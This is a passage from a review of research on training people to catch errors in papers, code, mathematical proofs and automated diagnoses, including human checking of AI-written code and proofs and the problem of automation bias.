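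Evidence is mixed on whether longer education makes people better reviewers. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. Houry and colleagues cite research in which formal research training did not predict who would review well. Any link may also exist because people who choose a year of statistics were already more careful readers. Patel's *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* (2014) raises the possibility that it is too late to teach people to review by the time they start reviewing, which would be an argument for starting with students.

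The neurology trial, which gave residents five faulty papers and a mentor to discuss them with, came closest to what the defenders propose. It found no measurable benefit, but the papers came two months apart and most residents skipped at least one. So none of these trials gave participants frequent practice with prompt, specific feedback, and the claim that such practice would work remains untested on reviewers of papers.

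Longer training would also make drop-out worse. In the *BMJ* trial, which asked for three reviews and at most a day of teaching, about half of the eligible reviewers declined to join, and nearly a third of those who joined were missing from the final analysis. Those who left early had found the fewest errors. A journal that relies on volunteers would have trouble keeping the people who most need a longer course. An employer who pays staff to check AI-written reports could make the training part of the job.

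## Can code reviewers be trained to find defects?

Software companies pay people to check one another's work, so they can require training that a journal could only offer to volunteers. Their oldest method is formal inspection, which Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976. A small team reads a document individually, meets to record its defects, and later confirms that the author has fixed them. This can take up to 3% of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). Most companies now prefer modern code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change in an online tool, without a meeting. This takes less effort, but reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and what the author intended. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. *The End of Code Review* uses these findings to argue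 for replacing human reviewers with AI agents, but they could equally be a reason to train the reviewers.

### Examples, practice and false alarms

Researchers have rarely trained inspectors and then measured which defects the inspectors found. The most obvious training method is to show people defects from earlier work. Chowdhury and Land tested this in two experiments (*The impact of training-by-examples on inspection performance using two laboratory experiments*, 2004) and got conflicting results. They took the conflict as indirect evidence that inspectors also need a good process to follow.

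Land, Tan and Bin (2005), in *Investigating training effects on software reviews*, then included the inspection process in the training. They divided 86 people into four groups. One had no training, and the other three learned how to carry out an inspection. Of those three, one had no further training, one then practised, and one then studied worked examples. Land and colleagues considered both practice and worked examples very promising but couldn't establish which was better. Neither changed how often people reported defects that weren't there.

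The result on false alarms is the important one, because nobody counted them in the *BMJ* trial. Inspectors who find more defects without raising more false alarms have become more skilled, not just more suspicious. But with only about 21 people per group, this experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in false alarms.

A larger study seems to contradict it, but that study didn't teach anyone to review. In *Do Individuals' Experience and Task Training Really Affect Software Review Performance?*, Wong and Wilson (2003) gave 192 information systems students an hour to find defects in a design document and asked them about training they had already had. They concluded that experience improved performance but training did not, though only 36 of the students reported any training.

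The figures don't support a firm conclusion about that training. Its correlation with the number of real defects found was 0.21, slightly above the 0.18 for reviewing experience, and more training also went with fewer false alarms (−0.27). Wong and Wilson call these training correlations non-significant, but a correlation of 0.21 among 192 people would be significant. They probably calculated it from the 36 trained students alone, in which case it compares students with more and less training and leaves out those with none. The evidence for experience is also thin, because a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation between students. The correlation for experience in the software industry was 0.05.

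### What one instruction can do

A course takes time to develop and attend, and part of its effect may come from telling people what to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested how much an instruction can achieve by itself. In their online experiment, 150 people, most of them software engineers, reviewed a 160-line change to a Java program. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the change. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

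Braz and colleagues gave one group of reviewers no special instructions. They told the others that they were interested in security problems, and also gave some of them a checklist.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
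| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a flaw. That number is a ratio of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Across both flaws, reviewers without instructions found 8 out of a possible 66, or 12%, while reviewers with the instruction and no checklist found 44 out of 82, or 54%. The odds rose from 0.14 to 1.16, a little over eightfold, but the share of flaws found rose about 4.4-fold. Detection of MD5 nearly tripled, while detection of the password in the log rose fifteenfold, though only one person had found it without instructions.

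Even a 4.4-fold increase is far larger than the one at the *BMJ*, where a day of training raised the share of major errors that reviewers found from 24% to about a third. The comparison is loose, because the *BMJ*'s errors were of many kinds, while the two defects here were both of a kind that the instruction named.

Braz and colleagues didn't analyse false alarms, so a greater readiness to object could in principle explain the result. But if the reviewers without instructions wrongly objected to 1% of the lines on security grounds, the others would have had to object wrongly to about 14%, or 23 of the 160 lines, to find 54% of the flaws with the same d′. People are unlikely to write that many unfounded comments on such a short change. The instruction more probably changed what the reviewers paid attention to while reading, as it did for the proofreaders whom Schotter and colleagues told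 to expect wrong words.

The reviewers' explanations only partly fit this account. Among the 26 uninstructed reviewers who missed MD5, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience, with ten mentions. Only five said they had been concentrating on something other than security. Yet the instruction cut the share who missed MD5 from 79% to 39% without teaching them anything about it. Some who blamed a lack of knowledge may have known enough to spot the flaw if they had been thinking about security. Others might have looked MD5 up, which was easy in an online experiment. The groups may also have differed in who finished, because 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment did not.

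An earlier experiment also found that many people miss a flaw even after a warning. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people in 2021 to review a change that failed to check its input properly. One version let an attacker insert database commands, and the other let an employee receive money by "buying" a negative number of holiday days. The researchers then warned everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let them look again. Many of those who had missed it now found it, but 60 people, or 41%, still did not. Everyone who looked again had been warned, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look rather than the warning.

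Security training might help these people, since telling them where to focus wasn't enough. For the rest, a standing instruction to check every change for security problems would be cheaper than a course.

An instruction like this works only if somebody knows which kind of error to name. Reviewers asked to "look for security problems" can recall a familiar set of flaws, but they already know to "look for mistakes". Reviewers who concentrate on one kind of flaw may also miss others. Braz and colleagues removed all the other defects they could find from the 2022 program, so we can't tell from their experiment what the security-minded reviewers would have overlooked.

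Poor direction can lead reviewers towards minor problems. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional programmers carried out 72 reviews, some of which started from an automatically generated review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which appears to summarise the same experiment, reports that the generated reviews redirected people's attention and helped them find more minor issues, but did not increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time.

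### Checklists and reading roles

In Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment, checklists added almost nothing to the effect of instructing reviewers to check, even though the shorter checklist included items that pointed to both flaws. The COBPeer checklist for reports of medical trials seemed to help beginners much more, but the usual reviewers in that comparison were not instructed to check the same items, so some of the apparent benefit may have come from the request to check rather than from the list.

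Older research on checklists has mixed results. In one study that Braz and colleagues cite, students using a checklist found more defects than students reading without one, and raised half as many false alarms. Three other studies found no significant difference. Most of this research concerns formal inspections, and Braz and colleagues warn that its results don't transfer seamlessly to modern code review. Researchers had run few experiments on checklists in modern review by 2022, though Gonçalves and colleagues had registered one to test whether checklists and explicit guidance help.

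*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) explains why checklists might not work well. Companies usually base them on past defects, so inspectors may overlook new kinds. The lists often contain too many questions, with little advice on how to answer them. An inspector can also tick every box without writing down any analysis that a colleague could check.

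Perspective-based reading is meant to avoid these problems. Each inspector reads the code from the viewpoint of someone who will have to work with it, such as a tester, and produces something from it, for example a set of test cases, a description of what a function does, or a diagram of which functions call which. To write a test for a function, the inspector has to work out what the function should do. The technique therefore partly addresses Spinellis's complaint that nothing forces a reviewer to understand AI-generated code.

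Laitenberger and colleagues compared perspective-based reading with checklists in three studies with a total of 60 professional developers at the German company Bosch Telecom. Teams of two found more defects with perspective-based reading and spent less effort per defect. The studies were quasi-experiments, meaning that the researchers didn't fully control who used which technique and when, so other differences could have contributed to the results.

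The result also concerns teams, and a team can improve without either member becoming a better reader. Suppose two inspectors each find half the defects in a program. Together they find 50% if they find the same half, about 75% if their finds are unrelated, and 100% if their finds don't overlap. Inspectors with different roles will probably find fewer of the same defects. For a company that can afford two reviewers, assigning them different roles may therefore be easier than improving either one's skill. Laitenberger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Porter and colleagues in which two inspectors were significantly more effective than one, but four were little better than two.

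Other reading techniques have had less consistent results. Laitenberger and colleagues count five experiments on a technique that gives inspectors questions about a particular class of defect, and three were favourable. In the other two, the participants knew little about the subject of the documents and had to learn too many new things at once. In an experiment with another technique, students who used it found fewer defects than those who read without a special technique, though differences in experience may have distorted the comparison. If a technique is hard to learn, a short course in it could at first make people worse at finding defects.

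### Games, homework and planted bugs

Several university teachers have tried to teach review by giving students faulty code to practise on. *A Serious Game Approach to Introduce the Code Review Practice* (Ardic and Tuzun, 2024) describes a computer game developed by researchers at Delft and Bilkent universities. Players read short programs, mark the planted defects and classify each one. Most of the 280 students who tried it finished playing within an hour.

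The students took the same 24-question quiz before and after the game, and their average score rose from 61 to 70 out of 100. They improved most on questions about classifying defects, where the number of correct answers rose by 23%. It rose by only 7% on questions about what small pieces of code do and what is wrong with them, which are closer to actual reviewing. The study had no comparison group, and repeating the same questions within about two hours could account for some of the gain. Ardic and Tuzun acknowledge that students would forget some of the classification, and that only a follow-up could show a lasting improvement in their ability to detect defects.

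Playing also made the students more confident. Beforehand, 46% gave the lowest rating to their confidence in their code review knowledge and skills, and afterwards the most common rating was the middle one. The neurology residents with mentors also felt they had learned more than the tests could detect, so confidence is weak evidence of skill. Adding game features to a review tool without designing them to teach may do even less. In an experiment with 183 students, summarised in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, such a tool did not affect the quality of reviews.

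*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) describes a longer trial with 220 students in an algorithms course at Purdue University. In each of six homework assignments, half the students solved a hard problem and the other half graded ChatGPT's answer to it. The graders had to find any bug in the algorithm or proof and decide whether it was minor or major. The halves swapped roles midway through the term.

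Grading flawed answers had little effect on the students' exam results. On the final exam, one half of the students averaged 58.2 out of 113 and the other half 59.1. The two halves also did about equally well on a question that used the same idea as a problem one half had solved and the other had graded. But the exams tested problem solving, and nobody tested whether the practice had made the students better at finding errors.

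The homework scores are only a rough measure of how well they did at that. Students earned an average of about 60% of the marks for grading in the first half of the term and 67% in the second. Different students did the grading in each half, and the topics also differed, so the increase isn't evidence of improvement. Dickey and colleagues deliberately chose problems that ChatGPT consistently got wrong, so a student who noticed the pattern could have assumed every answer was faulty and only had to find the fault.

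That method of finding material will also become harder to use. The trial relied on GPT-4o in early 2025, and the models of late 2026 would probably solve many of the same problems. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* by planting bugs in correct AI-written code. Students in a first programming course at the University of Auckland described a program in words, and a model wrote it. If the program passed hidden tests, the system had the same model insert a small bug, then checked that the new version still ran but failed a test. One bug started a loop one position beyond the end of a list, and another made the program count every negative number twice.

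The study involved 917 students. When the first code they saw contained a planted bug and they edited it by hand, 92% got the program working without asking the model again. Half of the edits at that stage changed no more than four characters. But the students already knew from the failing tests that something was wrong, so they practised finding and fixing a bug, not deciding whether there was one. In the few cases where the system failed to insert a bug, they could see from the tests that the code was sound. Many students said the exercise had made them more careful about checking code. Pădurean and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't test the students later, so they can't say whether the students would find a similar bug in code that had passed all its tests.

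### Reviewing code that a machine wrote

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that formal research on how experienced developers oversee coding agents is still lacking. The studies below did not train their reviewers, so they provide evidence of how well reviewers perform before training, but not of what they could learn.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors who work on ChatGPT reviewed code that other people had inserted bugs into. The contractors had considerable experience with the programming language and spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, but AI critics caught many more of the bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of the subject, and then to the difficulty of the tasks. Short reviews may be the easiest of these to change, since an employer can ask for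 longer ones. Greenhalgh stopped after three fatal flaws because she thought they were enough, and the contractors may have made similar decisions.

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) reports that first-year programming students often misunderstood AI-written code because its style was unfamiliar, they knew too little programming, or they overestimated how likely the code was to be correct. Students who can't yet follow the code would need more than training in review.

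Being told that a machine wrote the code also affects how people read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by an AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

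The label made people look longer. They spent about 15 more seconds (60% more) on one 25-line passage, but little or no extra time on very short ones. Many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length as before, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that they read it no more closely. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many people found them, so nobody knows whether the extra time was useful.

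Twelve of the 32 also said they looked for different things in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and style, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. Braz and colleagues' results suggest that what reviewers look for could greatly affect which defects they find. Cotroneo and colleagues found more high-risk security vulnerabilities in AI-written code than in human code, and a reviewer who is thinking about style is likely to miss them.

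The reviewer is often the person who asked for the code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined changes to public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to roughly 14%, about the same as for changes written by people. But for 40% of the agents' changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had requested the code. By comparison, 22% of human changes had no independent reviewer. Developers who review code they requested may see what they intended instead of what is there, as writers do when they proofread their own text.

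## Can readers of proofs be trained to find the faulty step?

A proof fails only if some step doesn't follow or the steps don't add up to the theorem, so readers can practise a single habit, asking why each line follows from what came before. Students can learn this habit from a booklet in about 15 minutes, and it helps them understand proofs. There seems to be no published trial of whether it also helps them reject faulty proofs.

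### Eight students and four arguments

For *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight American undergraduates who were four or five weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each student read four arguments, written by students from an earlier year, for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Inglis and Alcock later used the same four arguments in their eye-tracking study.

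| Argument | What is wrong with it | Right verdicts at first (of 8) | Right verdicts at the end (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Many errors, including one letter for two numbers | 4 | 5 |
| (b) | Nothing | 5 | 8 |
| (c) | Gives no reason for its main step | 4 | 6 |
| (d) | Assumes what it sets out to prove | 2 | 7 |

At first, 46% of the students' verdicts were right, which Selden and Selden compare with guessing. That comparison is a little harsh, because the students could answer "unsure" and did so in nine of the 32 cases, and 15 of their 23 firm verdicts were right. By the end of the interview, which took about an hour, 81% of the verdicts were right.

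Some of this improvement came from requiring the students to give a firm verdict at the end. Tossing a coin in the nine unsure cases would have raised their score to about 61%. Some of it probably came from the interviewer, who also taught their course and kept asking questions. One student first called argument (d) a proof, but changed her mind after a few neutral questions, such as whether she had finished, and half a minute of silent thought. She traced the problem to the start of the argument only after the interviewer asked where the letter m had come from, and m first appears in the faulty line.

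Rejections of (a) and (d), the two clearly faulty arguments, doubled from 6 to 12 out of a possible 16, and at the end no student rejected the sound one. So the students don't seem to have just become more suspicious. But the study included only one sound argument, so it could easily have missed a rise in false alarms.

Students often rejected a flawed proof without giving the right reason. Seven students ended up rejecting (d), but only two said that it proved the converse (the theorem with its assumption and conclusion swapped). Weber describes a similar result, in which six of 13 mathematics students rejected a flawed proof in analysis, but only two of the six had a legitimate reason.

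The two students who recognised the converse were also the only ones who had proved the theorem themselves before reading the arguments. Attempting a proof first may be good preparation, or these two may have known more mathematics. Attempting a proof can also mislead the reader, as when one of the two made a false start on her own proof and then wrongly saw the same misstep in argument (a).

Most of the errors the students noticed were in single lines. Many spent a long time on a muddled calculation in (a) that didn't affect whether the argument worked. They also relied on whether an argument made sense to them. One said of (d), which argued for the converse, that she could "see it better than the rest".

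### A booklet of questions

The booklet *Self-Explanation Training for Mathematics Students* by Alcock, Hodds and Inglis tells readers to stop after each line of a proof and explain it using earlier lines or what they already know. It also tells them to ask themselves whether they understand the ideas in the line, why the author used those ideas, and how they connect to the rest of the proof.

The booklet also warns against two easier habits. One is paraphrasing, or restating the line in other words. The other is monitoring, where the reader only notes that they are following, as in "OK, I understand that 2(k + l + p) is an even integer". To explain that line, the reader has to add that k + l + p is a whole number and that twice any whole number is even.

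In 2014, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis published three experiments on this training in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*. In the first, they randomly divided 76 mathematics students at Loughborough University into two equal groups. One group spent about 20 minutes on a computer-based version of the training, and the other read about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then read a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and commented aloud on each line.

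The students could still see the proof while they answered 14 questions about it, such as why a line followed or how the argument applied to an example. The trained students averaged 18.2 marks out of 28, and the untrained students averaged 14.2. The averages were 0.95 standard deviations apart (d = 0.95, not to be confused with the d′ of signal detection). If the scores follow bell curves, the average trained student did better than about 83% of the untrained students.

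The untrained students also went through the proof aloud, line by line, so slowing down can't explain the gain. The two groups' comments differed in content. The trained students gave about twice as many explanations (11.5 on average, compared with 5.8), including about twice as many that supplied a definition or theorem the proof had left out.

The second experiment tracked students' eye movements as they read one proof before the training and another after it. Hodds and colleagues had usable recordings from 28 people. On the second proof, the trained group scored 7.6 out of 10 and the control group 5.6. The trained students' eyes also rested longer at each stop (301 milliseconds, compared with 276) and moved between lines more often, as mathematicians' eyes do. The groups' total reading times didn't differ significantly.

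The third experiment took place in ordinary calculus lectures. About half of 107 first-year students spent 15 minutes with the printed booklet, while the rest spent the same time with one about time management. The trained group scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on a proof they read immediately afterwards, and 0.35 higher on a different proof 20 days later.

These effects are smaller, but they are a better guide to what a course would achieve. With d = 0.41, the average trained student does better than about 66% of untrained students. In the first experiment, trained students got more help than a reader normally gets, because the researchers asked them to use the method on the same proof that the test covered.

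The result after 20 days is encouraging because the proof was new, so the students had kept a way of reading (near transfer) and not just the memory of one argument. It is not known whether the benefit would last longer. *Self-Explanation, Learning, and Retention of Statistics* (Ryan and Koppenhofer, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with 199 students in which self-explanation helped them learn statistical concepts but not retain them a semester later. That experiment tested memory for concepts, so it doesn't contradict the Loughborough result. *Improving proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Hodds, 2014) points out that all of the Loughborough participants came from one university.

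### Explaining a line that is wrong

The tests in these experiments measured how well students understood correct proofs, and students were not asked to decide whether a proof was valid. Researchers have tended to study the two skills separately. Komatsu (2017) lists training studies under the understanding of correct proofs and treats validation as another line of research.

A validation test would have been easy to add to the first experiment. Two years earlier, Inglis and Alcock had shown students a flawed proof of a similar theorem, about primes with remainder 1. Hodds and colleagues could have given that proof to half of each group and asked everyone whether the proof they read was valid.

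The training could plausibly help readers find errors. Readers can't judge a reason that a proof leaves out until they work out what it is, and the trained students supplied about twice as many of these reasons. Hodds and colleagues suggest that students miss errors because they don't read thoroughly, not because they can't reason, and the booklet teaches thorough reading.

But the booklet presents every proof as correct, so its readers practise working out why a line is true without ever having to check it for errors. Here is a faulty proof that if n is a positive whole number and n² is even, then n is even.

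1. Let n = 2k, where k is a whole number.
2. Then n² = 4k² = 2 × 2k².
3. So n² is even, which completes the proof.

A reader who checks the algebra will find no error. The square of 2k is 4k², which is twice 2k², and twice a whole number is even. The last line also contains a phrase from the theorem.

A reader who asks why line 1 is true should get stuck. Writing n as 2k assumes that n is even, which is what the proof was supposed to show. The proof can start only from the assumption that n² is even, but it doesn't reach that until line 3. It has instead proved the converse, which is also true, that if n is even then n² is even. A correct proof could start from an odd n, written 2k + 1. Its square is 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is also odd, so n² can be even only when n is.

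However, a trained reader could also explain line 1 by saying that n is even, so the proof is using the definition of an even number. The booklet gives almost this sentence as a model explanation, but for a proof that had properly assumed its numbers were even. Here the explanation sounds just as good but doesn't reveal the error. To find the error, the reader has to ask how we know that n is even, and then look back at the theorem.

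The same error is slightly harder to see in argument (d) of Selden and Selden's study. The argument correctly starts from the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3, and n = 3m appears only after that. A reader who asks why n = 3m follows will find that the only justification is the theorem being proved.

One of the booklet's practice proofs contains an accidental error that can serve as a test. The proof supposes that there is a smallest positive number r, and says that r < s for every positive number s. That is false when s is r itself, so the sign should be ≤. The argument still works after the correction, but a reader who only wants to know what the line is for will probably miss the error.

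Adding "how do we know?" to the booklet's questions would take one line. It might help people find errors, or it might lead them to object to sound steps they can't justify themselves. To find out, researchers would need to test people on a mix of faulty and sound proofs.

### Asking people to validate

Knowing that they have to judge a proof may not be enough to make readers ask that question unprompted. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) had experts and novices each read two proofs, one to understand it and the other to assess whether it was valid. They found negligible differences in readers' eye movements between the two tasks.

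The same result could have a different cause in each group, and eye movements alone can't show whether it does. Mathematicians may always check a proof when they try to understand it, whereas students may not know what else to do when asked to check one.

Instructions did change how people read in other experiments. Proofreaders who expected wrong words read differently from those who expected non-words, and code reviewers found far more security flaws when researchers told them to look for them. Those instructions named a kind of error, so "check that the proof never assumes its conclusion" might work better than "decide whether this proof is valid", which doesn't name one.

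The finding makes it less likely that a general instruction would improve checking, but it slightly strengthens the case for the booklet. If people read in much the same way to understand a proof as to validate it, then training that improves their reading for comprehension is more likely to improve their validation too.

### When somebody else does the explaining

The booklet makes readers produce their own explanations. A teacher could provide them instead, as Alcock had done for her analysis course with what she called e-Proofs. Each displayed a proof on a series of screens, with boxes and arrows to direct attention and a recorded commentary that explained the reasoning. Students liked them, giving an average rating of 25.5 out of 32 in a survey that about a third of the class answered.

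Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017), in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, gave students 15 minutes to study a proof of a calculus theorem, 21 of them as an e-Proof and 28 on paper. The two groups scored about the same on a test straight afterwards. When they retook it two weeks later, the e-Proof group's score had fallen by 2.8 points out of 18 and the paper group's by 1.3.

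The harm was small, although a lecturer's careful explanation should have helped. The two groups' average scores across both tests were almost identical, so the e-Proof group must have started roughly three quarters of a point ahead and finished about as far behind.

A second study suggests why it didn't. Roy and colleagues tracked students' eyes and found that the commentary barely changed which lines they spent longest on. Their eyes rested on each point for about 300 milliseconds while the commentary played, the same as for readers of a plain proof. When they read an e-Proof with the sound off, this fell to 287 milliseconds, which indicates less mental effort. Roy concluded in a doctoral thesis that the extra help let students "take a back seat". This fits the poorer retention but doesn't prove that taking a back seat caused it, since the two studies used different students.

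In the e-Proofs, a mathematician explained correct proofs. A language model can now write a commentary on any proof, including its own. If its proof assumes the conclusion in line 1, the model may explain that line just as smoothly, and a reader who relies on the explanation will pass over the one point where they might have got stuck.

A model may be more useful when it responds to explanations that the reader writes. Chen (2026) reports that students who wrote open-ended explanations and got feedback from a language model did better on transfer problems in calculus, and needed fewer than a third as many practice problems. In a separate classroom study, students who used a conversational chatbot more tended to do worse in exams, though weaker students may have used it more often. Neither result concerns finding errors.

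### From ten lines to thirty pages

Hodds and colleagues used proofs that fit on a single screen, and say they don't know whether the training helps with longer material such as textbooks. Loughborough University's guide for lecturers announced further studies on lecture notes and on how much prior knowledge matters.

Time is one obstacle. If an AI-written research proof fills 30 pages of 40 lines each, a reader who spends a minute explaining each line will need 20 hours. A referee might accept this for an important theorem, but much of the effort would be wasted, because the machine-written proofs in the First Proof project often covered routine steps in detail and hard ones only briefly.

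A long proof usually rests on lemmas, which are smaller results proved separately. A reader could start by writing down each lemma's assumptions and conclusion and where the main argument uses it, then ask the line-by-line questions only about the difficult steps. The kind of error in the proof about even numbers would then show up as a mismatch between, for example, a lemma on page 4 that proves A implies B and an argument on page 19 that uses it to get from B to A. This extension of the method is untested. It would probably have to be taught separately, since the students in Selden and Selden's interviews rarely commented on an argument's structure.

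Readers' lack of subject knowledge is a harder obstacle. For their first experiment, Hodds and colleagues chose a proof that needed only prime numbers, divisibility and routine algebra, so that every student could in principle answer the questions the training raised. With a research proof, such as the First Proof solution that misused an "almost everywhere" theorem, a reader may ask the right question without knowing enough to answer it. They could still send the question to a specialist, which would be more useful than guessing whether the proof is correct. But someone outside the field will also be unable to explain many of the sound steps, so the specialist could receive 200 questions, only one of which concerns the fatal error.

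## Does it help to teach people where AI systems go wrong?

A reader who knew where a language model tends to fail could ask a specialist five questions about a long proof instead of 200. Teaching people where a system fails differs from self-explanation and inspection courses, which deal with the work itself rather than the system that produced it. Psychologists first tried this kind of training on people who supervise automatic equipment, long before language models existed.

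### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators use the term "complacency" for checking an automated system less than one should. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it, leads to two kinds of error. People make omission errors by overlooking a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when a code reviewer approves a faulty change because the automated tests passed. They make commission errors by following wrong advice, as when a reviewer accepts an AI assistant's mistaken explanation of a bug.

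In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the others compete with monitoring for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training might still reduce it, and Manzey had already helped run experiments in which one method did.

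### Meeting a failure during training

In these experiments, engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two side tasks.

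*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which a diagnostic aid gave some students false diagnoses during training. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail. But they didn't watch the system any more closely while the aid reported no problems.

Bahner and colleagues then tested 23 students on the opposite failure, in which the aid misses a fault. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults that occurred in training. In the test, the aid gave nine correct alarms and then missed a fault for the first time. Among the students who had only been warned, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in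 training.

The difference between the groups had almost disappeared by the second fault that the aid failed to detect, which 22% of one group and 18% of the other missed. The warned students had apparently learned as much from one failure on the job as the others had from the training. At the end of the session the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with nearly equal numbers from each group. Students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault were no more likely to suspect that it could give a wrong diagnosis.

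A single failure can change how people check. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 students worked with a diagnostic aid until it gave a false diagnosis at the end of the session. Half of them had also seen a false diagnosis at the start. The aid was right 5 or 20 times before the final failure.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Followed the false diagnosis, no earlier failure | Followed the false diagnosis, one earlier failure |
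|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students without an earlier failure followed the false diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of the others. These rates are rough because they are based on only 11 errors in total.

In the longer sessions, which lasted two hours, students who had met an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. After about 20 correct diagnoses, the students who had met a failure trusted the aid again, but they kept checking as thoroughly as before. Reichenbach and colleagues take this as a sign that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. However, nearly all of the benefit in the table comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses the difference was three errors against two, so the continued checking did not clearly prevent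 mistakes at the end of the longer sessions.

More checking would not have helped some of the students. Five of the 11 who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The programmers who spent longer on code with an AI label may have done something similar.

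Unlike most auditors, the students had practised for about four hours at diagnosing seven kinds of fault without the aid, and had passed a test on it. The gauges also clearly contradicted the false diagnosis, so a student who checked them carefully would catch the error. Someone who doubts a line of a proof has no such gauge to check.

### From a model's errors to a lesson

Language models fail in more varied ways than a diagnostic aid, so meeting one or two failures may not teach people much. An alternative is to work out which kinds of case a model handles badly and teach those. This takes four steps:

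1. Collect the model's answers to questions whose correct answers are known, and find groups of similar questions that it often gets wrong.
2. Describe what the questions in each group have in common.
3. Teach people the descriptions, with examples.
4. Test whether the lessons change what people do on new cases.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding whether a group of questions is worth teaching people about. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

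| Group of questions | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with several steps | 80 | 520 | 80% | 0.15 |
| Converting units | 30 | 30 | 30% | 1 |
| Converting medieval grain measures | 4 | 1 | 4% | 4 |

The first description covers most of the errors but is almost useless as a warning, because the model gets 13% of these problems wrong, compared with 10% of all problems. The third is a reliable warning but rarely applies. Unit conversion is the best one to teach. Someone who checked only the 60 unit-conversion answers, without making a mistake, would find 30 of the 100 errors by reading 6% of the output. They would miss the 70 errors in the other 940 answers, so the lesson helps people decide where to start but doesn't justify skipping the rest.

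### A gain with traffic lights, none with language

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automated the first two steps. An algorithm searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on an AI system when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when it would have helped. A language model then described each group and revised the description using counterexamples. For one set of road pictures, the model first described a highway at night in various kinds of weather. After it was given similar pictures from outside the group, it added that the highway was uncongested.

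In each lesson, the learner answered an example with the AI's answer in view, then found out whether they and the AI had been right. Next, they read a description of the example's group, with advice on whether to rely on the AI for that group. Learners repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

In the first test, about 50 people in each condition had to say whether blurred pictures of roads contained a traffic light. Those who had the AI's help but no lessons were right 77.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for those who also had the lessons. People who took the lessons chose the AI's answer more often (25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5%), so the lessons didn't work by making people suspicious of the AI. People who took a shorter course, with practice and feedback but no descriptions, were right 80.4% of the time, which is too close to both of the other figures to show how much the descriptions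 contributed.

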